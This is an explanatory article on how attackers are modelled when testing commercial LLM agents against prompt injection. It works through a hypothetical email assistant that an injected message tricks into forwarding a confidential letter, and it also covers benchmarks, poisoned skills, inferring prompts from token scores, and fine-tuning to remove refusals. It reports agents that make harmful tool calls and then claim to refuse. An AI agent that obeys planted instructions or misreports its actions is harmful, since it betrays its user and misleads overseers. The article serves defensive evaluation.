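# Grey-box and black-box threat models for evaluating commercial LLM agents

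## Commercial LLM agents and the attackers they are tested against

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software. It may search the web, edit files, send email or pay bills, and it chooses what to do next after each step. Companies sell agents for tasks such as programming, office work and customer support. The model runs on the seller's or a supplier's computers, and the instructions and checks around it are often secret, so customers cannot fully inspect the agents they use.

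These agents read private data and act with their users' authority, so academic groups, government institutes and sellers test whether an outsider can take one over. Each test uses a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, can do, knows and can observe. Under a black-box threat model, the tester can only supply inputs and observe outputs. A grey-box tester also has some inside information, such as the definitions of the agent's tools or a log of its steps. Only a white-box tester has access to the model's internal numbers. Most published attacks assume black-box access. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 papers on prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into a model's input, and counted 28 that work under black-box constraints.

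### An email assistant, step by step

Suppose a company sells an email assistant that can list, open and send messages. A user asks it to summarise her inbox. A stranger who knows her address can send her a single message, which lands in the inbox with the rest.

The product is built around a language model, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers fixed by training. The model works on tokens. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of the company's programming agent, describes these as integers that index into the model's vocabulary. Each token stands for a word or part of a word. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and produces more tokens, which ordinary software turns back into text. The input sequence is called the context, and its maximum length is the context window. The only information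 available to the model is in its context and its weights.

The model only produces text, so the harness opens the mailbox. The harness is the software around the model that supplies instructions, tools, memory and checks. (Some developers call all or part of it a "scaffold", and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes how loosely people use both words.) Before the user types anything, the harness places a system prompt in the context. This prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, for instance that the assistant works for the owner of the mailbox and should keep its answers short. The harness also adds descriptions of the three tools, followed by the user's request.

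Then the agent loop starts. The model first outputs a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments, here a request to list the inbox. This text has no effect on the mailbox by itself. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that the application decides whether to execute the call, so a harness can check it first. If the call passes, the harness lists the inbox, adds the result to the context and queries the model again. The model then outputs a call to open the first message, the harness adds the text of that message to the context, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary reply, the summary, instead of another tool call.

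A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin, and each new query contains the earlier history. Once the email assistant opens the stranger's message, the message therefore stays in the context during every later decision, unless the harness shortens the history to save space.

The user sees the summary and perhaps a list of steps. How much more an outsider can see varies by product. OpenAI publishes the code of its Codex harness, so anyone can read how it assembles the context. But Bolin shows that the customer's machine receives the model's reasoning as a short summary and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

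### Why trusted and untrusted text share one sequence

The harness keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: system, user, assistant or tool. The stranger's email has the tool role because it arrived as the result of a tool call. The model takes a single sequence of tokens, so before each query a chat template joins the messages and inserts special markers to show where each begins and which role it has. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, stress that these markers are the only thing that distinguishes the developer's instructions from the text of a retrieved email. The model's architecture applies the same computation to both.

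An LLM agent that reads email may treat sentences in a message as commands, whereas an ordinary mail program only displays them. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many weaknesses of LLM applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, an attack in which text entered as data runs as a database command. Database programmers can send the command and the data separately, but chat templates offer no equivalent.

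Developers train models to give some roles more weight than others. In Codex, the order from most to least weight is system, developer, user and assistant. This ranking is a learned tendency and can fail. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models infer who is speaking more from the style of a text than from the markers around it.

An assistant that disregards every instruction it finds in an email could still summarise the email, but it could not carry out a request such as "deal with whatever my manager asked for this morning", because the instructions in the email are the task. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent and argue that existing tests and defences largely overlook them, which makes defences that suppress outside content look better than they would in daily use.

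### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. For example, a subscriber to an email assistant might try to get it to write material that the seller has trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. A stranger sends her an email containing instructions for the assistant, hoping that it will follow them when it opens the message and, for example, forward a confidential letter to the stranger's address. The user has only asked for a summary, but the assistant sends the letter with her authority. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the overriding instructions into the conversation. People often confuse these terms, and the programmer Simon Willison (2024) devoted a post to the difference, complaining that he saw "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking.

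Jailbreaks and injections need separate tests, because a good record against jailbreaks is weak evidence that an agent resists injections. A jailbreak succeeds when the model produces certain text. An injection against an agent usually has to produce an action, and Hofer and colleagues note that this takes specific tool calls with correct arguments. If the assistant agrees to forward a letter but gets the address wrong, the attacker gains nothing. A jailbreaking user also reads every reply and can rephrase at once, while an attacker who injects instructions through an email sends it once and may never learn what happened.

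### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model for the email assistant has to settle what the stranger wants, can do, knows and can observe.

The attacker's goal comes first because it determines what counts as a successful attack. NIST groups attackers' goals into breaking a system's availability, violating its integrity, compromising privacy and enabling misuse. Forwarding the confidential letter compromises privacy. The stranger could instead attack integrity by getting a false statement into the summary, or availability by keeping the assistant from finishing. Jailbreakers want to enable misuse. Costa and colleagues add the goal of running up the victim's costs through needless steps.

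Capability describes what an attacker can access or change. The stranger has what NIST terms resource control, the ability to alter content that the model will take in while it runs, though here that content is limited to one email. The stranger lacks query access to the user's own assistant, meaning the ability to send it questions and get answers, but can buy a subscription, set up a mailbox and practise on a copy. A threat model that rules out all query access therefore assumes less effort than most attackers would make.

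An attacker's knowledge is what they have found out in advance: which product the user has, what its tools are, what the system prompt contains, and what the user is likely to ask for. Hofer and colleagues assume the attacker knows the agent's full design, following Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. They separately vary whether the attacker has the model's weights and whether the attacker knows the exact task the user will set. An attacker may, for example, know exactly what the user will ask but not which model will answer.

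Observation is the information an attacker gets back during the attack. In the threat model of Costa and colleagues, the attacker cannot see the model's inputs or replies but can see the effects of some tool calls. The stranger is in this position and learns that the attack worked when the letter arrives. Someone practising on a purchased copy sees more, including the assistant's replies, and some services also return the probability that the model gave to each token. Observation differs from knowledge held beforehand, which only helps with the first attempt, because it gives the attacker feedback for improving the attack.

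### Attack success rate and AgentDojo

The usual result of a test is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under a stated test:

ASR = (attempts in which the attacker's goal is met) / (all attempts)

To calculate this fraction, a tester needs a set of attempts and a way to decide which succeeded. Much research on agents takes both from *AgentDojo*, a simulated environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It has four domains: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; travel booking; and banking. Each domain contains invented data, such as the messages in an inbox, and tools that read or change it.

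A user task is an honest request, such as counting the day's appointments. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending a security code to an outside address. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same domain and puts the attack text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, in an email or on a web page. The email assistant would belong in the workspace domain, with writing the summary as its user task and forwarding the letter as its injection task.

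| Domain | User tasks | Injection tasks in 2024 | Pairings in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The US AI Safety Institute's version of the collection, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, later added workspace injection tasks about mass data theft. The *AgentDojo* edition in Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests, lists 14 injection tasks for the workspace, which makes 560 pairings in that domain and over 900 in total.

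AgentDojo judges each attempt by running fixed code that inspects the state of the environment after the agent has finished, for example to check whether an email went to the attacker's address or money left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over using a second language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. Inspecting the environment also avoids relying on the agent's own report. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked when the database contains no reservation.

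State checks are strict, and they detect only what their writers thought to check. One travel task has two parts, booking the most expensive hotel in Paris and emailing the user's personal details to the attacker. The attack's success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o was 0%, although the agent often did one of the two, which would still harm the user.

An agent can also have a low ASR because it completes few tasks of any kind, so AgentDojo also reports the share of user tasks that the agent completes, both with and without an attack. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark based on AgentDojo, leaves out the workspace domain because the agents under test completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of that domain's cases. Counting those cases as successful defences would overstate how well the agents resist attacks. Hofer and colleagues describe another control, in which AgentDojo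 gives the agent the injection task directly, as a user request, to test whether the agent can complete it.

An agent's attack success rate (ASR) depends on the test setup and the attacker as well as the model. On AgentDojo's own leaderboard, one version of GPT-4o has an ASR of 47.7%. Inspect Evals ran the same version against the same kind of attack and got 31.4%, although the agent completed about 69% of user tasks in both tests when there was no attack. Inspect Evals runs the agent loop in its own software and fixes the tasks at one version, and either could explain the gap. The attacker matters even more. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. After testers developed new attacks against that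 model, the best one succeeded in 81%.

In AgentDojo, a researcher can look up why an attempt failed because the harness is open and records every tool call. Someone testing the commercial email assistant can only send a message containing instructions and see whether the email it asks for arrives. If it arrives 5 times in 100, the model may have disregarded the instructions in the other 95 cases, a filter may have removed the message before the model read it, or the assistant may never have opened it. The tester cannot see inside the agent, and so cannot tell from the 5% success rate which of these happened.

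## What black-box, grey-box and white-box mean

A tester who sends a commercial email assistant a message and checks whether a letter arrives is using a black-box threat model. Researchers applied the labels black-box, grey-box and white-box to ordinary software and image classifiers before LLM agents existed. Fields still use the labels differently, so two tests can have the same label even though their attackers had very different information.

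### NIST's definitions

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, defines all three terms by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, its architecture (how the network's layers fit together) and its hyperparameters (the settings developers choose for training). The definition also covers attackers who know which defences the developers have added. Testers make this very strong assumption mainly to see how a system holds up in the worst case.

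A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system. They may be able to query the model but don't know how the developers trained it. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have.

Grey-box attacks cover the range between black-box and white-box. The attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights but often withhold the training data. When they do, someone who downloads the model is a grey-box attacker by NIST's definition. Hofer and colleagues classify the same access, which is enough to compute gradients, as white-box.

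Black-box attackers also differ in what they get back from a query. In a score-based attack, the model returns its confidence in each possible answer, for example that a picture is 71% likely to show a cat. In a decision-based attack, it returns only the word "cat". Vassilev and colleagues count both as black-box, but scores are much more informative. Suppose f(x) is the model's score for "cat" when one pixel of the picture has the value x. The attacker can make the pixel slightly brighter and slightly darker, by an amount h, and estimate how steeply the score changes:

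slope ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

Repeating this for other pixels gives an estimate of the gradient without access to the weights. If the model returns only labels, most small changes leave the answer the same, so the attacker needs another method, such as moving at random along the boundary where the label flips. Recent black-box attacks of both kinds typically fool a classifier in fewer than 1,000 queries.

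Vassilev and colleagues wrote these definitions for predictive AI, which includes systems that classify images or detect malware. Their chapter on generative AI, which covers LLMs and agents, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals and capabilities but has no section on the attacker's knowledge. An agent has a system prompt, tools, a user's task and a series of steps, and the NIST definitions do not specify how much of this a grey-box attacker knows.

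### Rival meanings of grey-box

In security research, a grey-box attacker has some of the developers' private information. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a review of 85 papers, gives designs, training details, logs and documentation as examples of this information. Its examples of grey-box attackers include development partners, suppliers and insiders with limited authority. The review describes the black-box model as the most realistic one for commercial applications.

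Software testers use "grey-box" for a way of watching a program run. This use comes from fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of randomly altered inputs to find ones that make it fail. A black-box fuzzer alters the inputs blindly. A grey-box fuzzer records what the program does with each input, and when one triggers new behaviour, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further.

*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to agents. Ordinary fuzzers record which branches of the code have run, but an agent can run the same code when it reads a file as when it overwrites one, so *VeriGrey* records the sequence of tool calls instead. The tester is a defender, such as the agent's developer, who can run the agent as often as needed. The method requires a record of each run, so knowing the agent's design is not enough.

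Auditors, who evaluate AI systems from outside the company that built them, use "grey-box" in yet another sense. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines grey-box access as a limited view into the model's workings, such as its activations (the values its inner layers compute) or the probability it assigned to each possible next token. Casper and colleagues put documentation, source code and the developer's own test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. An auditor who receives only a design document would be grey-box in Hossain and colleagues' sense, but Casper and colleagues would still call the auditor's access to the model black-box.

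Sources disagree most directly on whether access to token scores is grey-box or black-box. *Diff Mining* (2026) presents a method for finding what further training changed in a model. The method needs the scores for the next token, and the paper calls this grey-box access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, divides black-box access into two settings. The attacker receives a score for every possible token in the first and sees only the generated text in the second. The first setting provides the same information that *Diff Mining* uses. NIST also classes score-based attacks as black-box.

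Some papers define these terms differently. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) calls an attacker grey-box if they can observe the model's responses and black-box if they can only supply inputs. By that definition, anyone who chats with a commercial assistant has grey-box access. *DAFAR* (2021), which presents a defence for neural networks, assumes a grey-box attacker who knows the model but doesn't know it is defended.

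### A profile of the attacker

Researchers noticed the problem well before LLM agents existed. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) pointed out that one paper's "black-box" attacker knew every feature the target model used, while another paper's had only the raw data. They gave the example of a commercial malware detector with a public architecture, private training data, and a mixture of known and secret features. Such a detector has no obvious place on a scale from black to white. They proposed describing an attacker along four dimensions: knowledge of the features, the learning algorithm and the training examples, and the ability to change the input. They used the terms black-, grey- and white-box only for the learning algorithm.

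Attackers also differ in what they can observe. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) objected in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that the usual black-box attacker could see the network's full output for as many inputs as they liked, while real services are often more restrictive. They defined separate settings for attackers with few queries, partial scores, or only labels.

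A service can keep its model's weights secret and still reveal a lot about the model. Some AI services explain their answers, for example by returning a gradient that shows which parts of the input mattered. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey), reviewed 25 attacks that exploit such explanations. The review describes an experiment by Milli and colleagues in which an attacker tried to copy a network that classifies images of handwritten digits. The attacker needed 1,000 queries to make a copy with 95% accuracy when the service returned only labels, but only 10 when it returned gradients. Describing both attacks as black-box would hide this difference in the number of queries.

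For an agent, a useful profile has at least nine rows. The table shows them for two attackers who want the email assistant to forward the user's confidential letter. Both have bought a subscription and practise on their own copy of the assistant. The black-box attacker is a stranger to the user. The grey-box attacker once worked with the user and kept the setup notes, which list the assistant's tools and the fixed request the user runs every morning. The grey-box attacker's copy also keeps an execution trace, a record of the agent's tool calls and their results.

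| | Black-box attacker | Grey-box attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | No |
| Token scores | No | No |
| System prompt | No | No |
| Tool definitions | No, but can guess that the assistant reads and sends email | Yes, for all three tools |
| User's task | Guesses that she will want a summary | Knows the exact request |
| Defence | Unknown | Unknown |
| Execution trace | No, sees only replies and sent mail | Yes, on the practice copy |
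| Success signal | Whether a letter arrives | Whether a letter arrives |
| Number of tries | 20 on the practice copy, then one email to the user | 20 on the practice copy, then one email to the user |

The trace helps the grey-box attacker because it shows near misses. If the assistant tries to send the letter and gets the address wrong, both attackers see that nothing arrived, but only the grey-box attacker sees how close the attempt came. Neither attacker has a trace from the user's own assistant.

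If every row held only a yes or a no, there would be 2⁹ = 512 possible profiles and three labels to describe them. Two recent papers on agents, for example, use quite different profiles that could both reasonably be called "grey-box". The attacker in *IterInject* (2026) lacks the weights, the system prompt and the user's request, but can watch the agent's visible actions and their results. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), which tests agents in commercial use, the attacker knows the context of the task and can inspect the public tool interface, but cannot see the private instructions or safety logic.

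Giving an attacker more information does not always raise the measured success rate. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, introduced the best attack so far for attackers who see only the few highest scores. That attack still did worse than existing attacks that use only labels, a setting researchers had studied far more. A weak result under a profile that gives the attacker more information may therefore mean only that nobody has yet learned to use that information well.

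### Access to the model and knowledge of the task

Hofer and colleagues use the box labels only to describe access to the model, and they classify the attacker's knowledge of the task separately. A "single-task" attacker knows the user's exact request and the contents of the environment, such as file names and addresses. A "task-universal" attacker knows only the general kind of work, for instance that the target is an email assistant, and needs one injection that succeeds across many requests.

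The difference is easier to see in their notation. Let x_fixed be the part of the context that the attacker does not control, which includes the system prompt, the user's request and the tool definitions. Let x_adv be the attacker's text, and let C be the operation that places this text inside an email or document. If y* is the output that the attacker wants from the model, a single-task attacker looks for the x_adv that maximises

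P(y* | C(x_fixed, x_adv)),

the probability of that output given the whole context. A task-universal attacker does not know which x_fixed the agent will have, so they collect k sample cases and look for a single x_adv that maximises the sum

P(y*₁ | C(x_fixed₁, x_adv)) + … + P(y*ₖ | C(x_fixedₖ, x_adv)).

The attacker's knowledge of the task determines which contexts go into the formula, and their access to the model determines how they can evaluate it. If they have the weights, they can calculate the probability and its gradient. Otherwise, they have to judge from the agent's behaviour how close an attempt came.

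This scheme classifies both attackers in the table as black-box, because neither has the weights. The automated black-box attacker in Hofer and colleagues' experiments is better informed than the table's grey-box attacker. It knows the agent's full design and, after each practice attempt, receives the agent's full response, any tool calls the attempt triggered, and a score from 1 to 10 from another language model. Zhang and colleagues would probably call this attacker grey-box, because the tool calls guide its search.

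The label is still clear in their paper, because they say it refers only to the model and then list what else the attacker knows. Their experiments can show how much the weights help an attacker who already knows the design, but not how much a secret system prompt would slow an attacker down, because all their attackers know the prompt.

Changing several rows at once makes a comparison harder to interpret. *AttriGuard* (2026), a defence against indirect prompt injection, distinguishes a "realistic" attacker, who does not know the user's specific task, from an "adaptive" one, who knows the task, the agent system and the defence, and watches the agent's inputs and outputs as it runs. If the adaptive attacker succeeds more often, the extra success could come from any of these advantages. Testing against both attackers is useful for estimating a range of risk, but it does not show which information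 is worth keeping secret.

### Four cases that are hard to classify

Some commercial agents combine an open-source client with a closed model. The harness of OpenAI's Codex is public, and so is the code of Gemini CLI, Google's programming agent, which Zhang and colleagues used as a test case. The client runs on the tester's computer, so the tester can read how it builds the context and add code that records every tool call. The model's weights remain on the company's servers, along with any checks the company runs there. A test of such an agent is therefore black-box for the model and grey-box for the harness. Calling the whole agent "black-box" would understate what an attacker can learn, since anyone can download the same client.

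The reverse case is a closed product built on an open-weight model. Suppose the seller of the email assistant uses such a model but keeps the assistant's system prompt and tools secret. An attacker who works out which model it is can download a copy and compute gradients on it. The attacker then has the function P in Hofer and colleagues' formula but still has to guess x_fixed, the secret part of the context. The seller may also have trained the model further, in which case the attacker's copy is related to the target model but not identical to it.

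The attack on the finished product is therefore a transfer attack, which the attacker develops with white-box access to one system and uses against another. Its success depends on how similar the two systems are. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks tuned on one model kept much of their effect on larger models of the same family but mostly failed on other companies' models. Reporting the test only as "white-box" would overstate what the attacker knew about the product, and "black-box" alone would omit the attacker's main advantage, the white-box access to the first system.

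A leaked system prompt changes one row of the profile. Hossain and colleagues would presumably then call the attacker grey-box. Casper and colleagues would treat the prompt as a deployment detail, so the attacker's access to the model itself would remain black-box. The label would also stay the same in Hofer and colleagues' scheme. The leak makes the attack easier if the prompt reveals, for example, which senders the assistant trusts, but the attacker may not be able to tell whether the leaked text is genuine and current.

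An attacker can also learn a hidden prompt without a leak. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows how to infer one from token scores. An attacker who is given token scores but not the system prompt may soon work out the prompt. Testers who leave the prompt out of the attacker's profile should therefore check what else the service returns.

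Fine-tuning, in which the provider trains a copy of its model on examples the customer supplies, is the hardest case to classify. Casper and colleagues list the ability to fine-tune under white-box access. They also describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any process on a model without being able to copy its weights. A commercial fine-tuning service allows much less. The customer can change the weights in one particular way but cannot read them, and so gains control over the model without learning much about it.

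The importance of a fine-tuning service depends on the attack. A customer who wants to get around the model's refusals can train a copy on examples of compliance and then use that copy, so for a jailbreak the service may matter more than any row in the table. The stranger who wants the confidential letter gains less, because fine-tuning a separate copy does not alter the model that reads the user's email, although the copy might be useful for practice. A threat model should list fine-tuning under the attacker's capabilities, even when the attacker's knowledge is black-box.

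### What a report has to state

A report on an agent test should at least answer every row of the profile, including the rows where the answer is no. Oksuz and colleagues similarly consider the label "black-box" incomplete on its own for privacy attacks. They also recommend naming the person who queries the system, the person whose data is at stake and the attacker. One person fills all three roles when the stranger practises on a purchased copy, but not when the user's own assistant opens the email. The report should therefore present observations from the two settings separately.

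The report should also explain how the tester got each piece of information. A seller may give the tester the system prompt to save time, or the tester may have found it online. The test could be identical in both cases, but only the online copy shows that an outsider could have obtained the prompt too. The report should also give the number of attempts. Nasr and colleagues assume large computing resources because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and a low success rate under that assumption means much more than the same rate after 20 attempts.

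An informative label for the grey-box attacker in the table might read: "The attacker has black-box access to the model, without token scores. The attacker knows the tool definitions and exact user task from setup notes, but not the system prompt or defence. Tool calls are visible only on a practice copy. The attacker gets twenty practice attempts, then one email, and success is judged by whether the letter arrived." With these four sentences, another tester could repeat the test or decide that the assumptions do not fit their own product.

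Comparisons between attacks need matching profiles. Suya and colleagues found papers that compared a new attack with older ones that had less information to work with. When they gave an older attack the same access as the new one, the claimed improvement disappeared. The same principle gives a way to measure what a single row is worth. Oksuz and colleagues define the contribution of an explanation as the attacker's result with it minus the result without it, while everything else stays fixed. For one piece of information about an agent, the equivalent is

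Δ = ASR with the information − ASR without it.

Suppose a black-box attacker succeeds in 5% of attempts, and an otherwise identical attacker with the execution trace succeeds in 15%. Under those conditions, the trace raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. If the second attacker also had 200 practice attempts instead of 20, it would be unclear how much of the 10-point difference came from the trace and how much from the extra practice.

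## Why testers treat the agent loop as a black box

A stranger who emails an agent only supplies text that the agent reads partway through its work, without changing its model or harness. Writing the agent loop as a formula shows where that text enters and how much of the loop an outsider cannot see.

### The loop as a formula

*AttriGuard* sets out the loop in a compact form. Let T be the user's task, Aₜ the agent's action at step t, and Oₜ the observation that follows, meaning the results of its tool calls. At the start of step t, the agent has the history

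Hₜ = (T, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁).

It draws its next action from a probability distribution π that depends on this history:

Aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ).

The harness adds the action and its results to the history, which becomes Hₜ₊₁.

For the email assistant, A₁ lists the inbox and O₁ is the list. A₂ opens the stranger's message and O₂ includes its text. If the message contains planted instructions, the observation becomes O₂′ and the history becomes H₃′, so the assistant draws its third action from π(· | H₃′). The user's task and π do not change. The stranger controls only part of O₂′, because the mail tool also returns the date and other details.

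Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, a survey of defences against indirect prompt injection (IPI), use a simpler version:

next tool call = agent(latest observation),

where the agent also keeps an internal state. They count an attack as successful if the agent's whole sequence of tool calls equals the sequence the attacker wanted. Taken literally, this would exclude an assistant that forwards the confidential letter and then carries on with the user's work. *AttriGuard* instead applies a yes-or-no check to the whole run, which can simply ask whether the letter went out.

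Someone testing a closed product sees the final state of the mailbox, the reply, and whichever actions the product displays, but not π or most of the history. The reply alone can be misleading. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated copies of services such as Gmail and PayPal. Agents in two of the four harnesses often made a harmful tool call and only afterwards refused to do it. A tester who read the refusal and did not check the account would wrongly record the attack as failed.

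### What a commercial product hides

In a commercial product, π covers everything that happens between an observation and the next action, and the language model is only part of this. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) divides an agent into a model and four pieces of ordinary software. One piece builds the first context, another runs the tool calls and builds each later context, a third decides when to stop, and the last formats the answer. According to the paper, calls to the model often pass through the model provider's filters too. An outsider who sends in text and looks at the result is testing all of this at once.

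A product may hide its filters and memory as well as its system prompt and the details of the agent's planning. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent, MultiOn, that let users hand over their credit card details. The card number could stay in the agent's long-term memory well after the purchase, and users could not inspect that memory.

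The seller can also change any of these parts without notice. If a tester makes ten attempts on Monday and ten more the following week, the second ten may run against a different model or a new filter. *Agent Hacks Agents* gives this as a reason to automate testing, since each update changes which attacks work.

*AttriGuard* assumes that even the defender has only black-box access to the model, because companies that build on models such as GPT-5 or Gemini cannot inspect the models' internal computations. For example, a company that sells an email assistant built on one of these models knows the assistant's system prompt, harness and filters, but has no more access to the model's weights than its customers do.

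Outsiders can still learn a lot about the tools. Product documentation usually lists what an agent can do and the permissions it needs. Many services also publish an interface for agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Chen and colleagues copied these interfaces for over 50 simulated environments, using widely adopted community versions where no official one existed. Their copies match the originals' tool names, descriptions, inputs and return formats. An attacker could build similar copies and practise attacks on them in private.

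An attacker with a paid account can learn more about the agent. Li and colleagues point out that an agent's logs, actions and replies give an attacker clues to its design and feedback for improving the attack.

### The argument from realism

Testers usually defend the black-box assumption by saying that it resembles a real attack. The argument has four premises:

1. Outside attackers do not have the model's weights.
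2. They can write content that the agent will read.
3. They can learn what tools the agent has.
4. A test should give the tester the same means as the attackers it represents.

If all four conditions hold, a tester of the email assistant should plant text in a message and use public information about the tools, without access to the model's weights. The test is then black-box for the model and grey-box for the tool definitions.

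Premise 1 is true of most attackers when the model is closed. It is false when the product runs on an open-weight model, and it would be false for anyone who stole a closed model's weights. In both cases, the attacker would still have to guess the system prompt and the filters.

Insiders and leaks can also give attackers knowledge that the tester lacks. An engineer at the company that sells the assistant may know its system prompt and filter rules without ever having had access to the weights. If the prompt leaks, outsiders may know it too. Premise 1 still holds for all these people, but a tester without the prompt may report a lower success rate than these attackers could achieve.

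Whether premise 2 holds depends on the kind of content. Anyone can send an email or post on a public website, but only an insider may be able to write to a company's internal database. Ji and colleagues assume that attackers can alter only the results of tool calls, and treat the agent's memory and tool descriptions as trustworthy. Chen and colleagues also let the attacker write to tool descriptions and "skills", which are packaged instructions for doing a task. Against an agent that ran GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, attacks through skills succeeded in 83.3% of cases, and attacks through the environment, which includes emails and web pages, in 22.2%. The two kinds of attack used different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. A tester who includes poisoned skills needs to explain how an outsider would get one installed.

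Premise 3 holds for most products that connect to well-known services, but it may be stronger than an attack requires. Hofer and colleagues observe that the agent's context already contains the tool definitions and the format for calling them. The planted text can therefore get the model to use this information without repeating it. For example, an attacker who plants a request to forward a message does not have to know that the tool is called "send_email".

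Researchers disagree about premise 4, which concerns the purpose of testing. Ji and colleagues say that attackers of deployed agents typically have little computing power and know little about their target, so ready-made attack templates are their most practical choice. If so, a test with templates estimates the risk from such attackers. But attackers can improve after the test, so a company that wants to know whether its defence will last needs to test against a stronger attacker.

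Independent testers also use black-box methods because they do not have the weights of proprietary models. *AutoDojo* criticises an earlier study of defences because its white-box attacks could not be extended to a large benchmark that includes such models. These testers would have to run black-box tests even if every serious attacker had stolen the weights, so the popularity of these tests is poor evidence that they are realistic.

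### Kerckhoffs's principle

The main argument against premise 4 is Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that only the key should have to stay secret. Auguste Kerckhoffs stated it in the 19th century, and Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". A key is short and can be replaced if it is stolen, while a design is much harder to replace and many people have to know it. Keeping the design secret may still slow an attacker down, but the defence should not depend on it.

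For the email assistant, this means asking whether a filter would still work against someone who had read its rules. An attacker could learn the rules from a leak or a former employee, or work them out by testing a purchased copy. If the filter stops only people who don't know its rules, its protection may disappear once attackers learn them, even if the product hasn't changed.

The principle applies imperfectly to agents because most have nothing that works like a key. The system prompt is a poor substitute, since the seller uses the same one for every customer and cannot easily tell when it has leaked. The user's request is private but often easy to guess. Some defences in Ji and colleagues' survey use something closer to a key. One wraps outside text in markers that change unpredictably each time, so an attacker who knows the method still cannot predict the marker. If the markers work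 as intended, a tester can reveal the whole design and keep only the current marker secret.

Hofer and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume the attacker knows the system's design, whereas Ji and colleagues' baseline attacker knows nothing about the agent, including which model it uses. Both groups ran their tests on AgentDojo, whose design is public, so both knew about the system they were testing. Ji and colleagues simulated the attacker's ignorance by using fixed templates that they didn't adapt to each target.

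Ji and colleagues' baseline estimates how often ready-made text from an attacker unfamiliar with the agent would work, while Hofer and colleagues estimate how often an attacker could succeed after studying the agent. The gap between their success rates does not show how much knowing the design helps, because Hofer and colleagues' attackers also search automatically for better wording, and the two groups used different models and selections of tasks.

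Ji and colleagues suspect that fixed templates make defences look stronger than they are, so they depart from their baseline in later experiments. There they give the attacker the user's likely request and, for some defences, text written to fit the defence's own system prompts. They argue for testing with uninformed attackers, but their paper also provides evidence that such tests are not enough.

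### Testing one model call

The word "agent" in a test's title can refer to very different systems. Some tests examine only the language model, others run the model in a research or public harness, and a few attack the finished product that customers use. Tests that make the same assumption about the attacker may therefore evaluate different systems.

Bazinska and colleagues' b3 benchmark tests the model alone, so no tool has to run. It freezes an agent at a single moment, for example just after the email assistant has opened the stranger's message. The benchmark gives the model the full context the agent would have at that point, with the attack inserted, and scores the output from 0 to 1 by how close it comes to the attacker's goal. A single moment is enough because, even in the full agent, the model has no information beyond its weights and this context.

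Each frozen moment is called a "threat snapshot". The snapshots cover 10 applications, and each snapshot has three levels of protection. The first level has a simple system prompt. The second has a stricter prompt and, where relevant, more ordinary content around the attack. The third uses the simple prompt again, but the same model also acts as a judge that checks for attacks.

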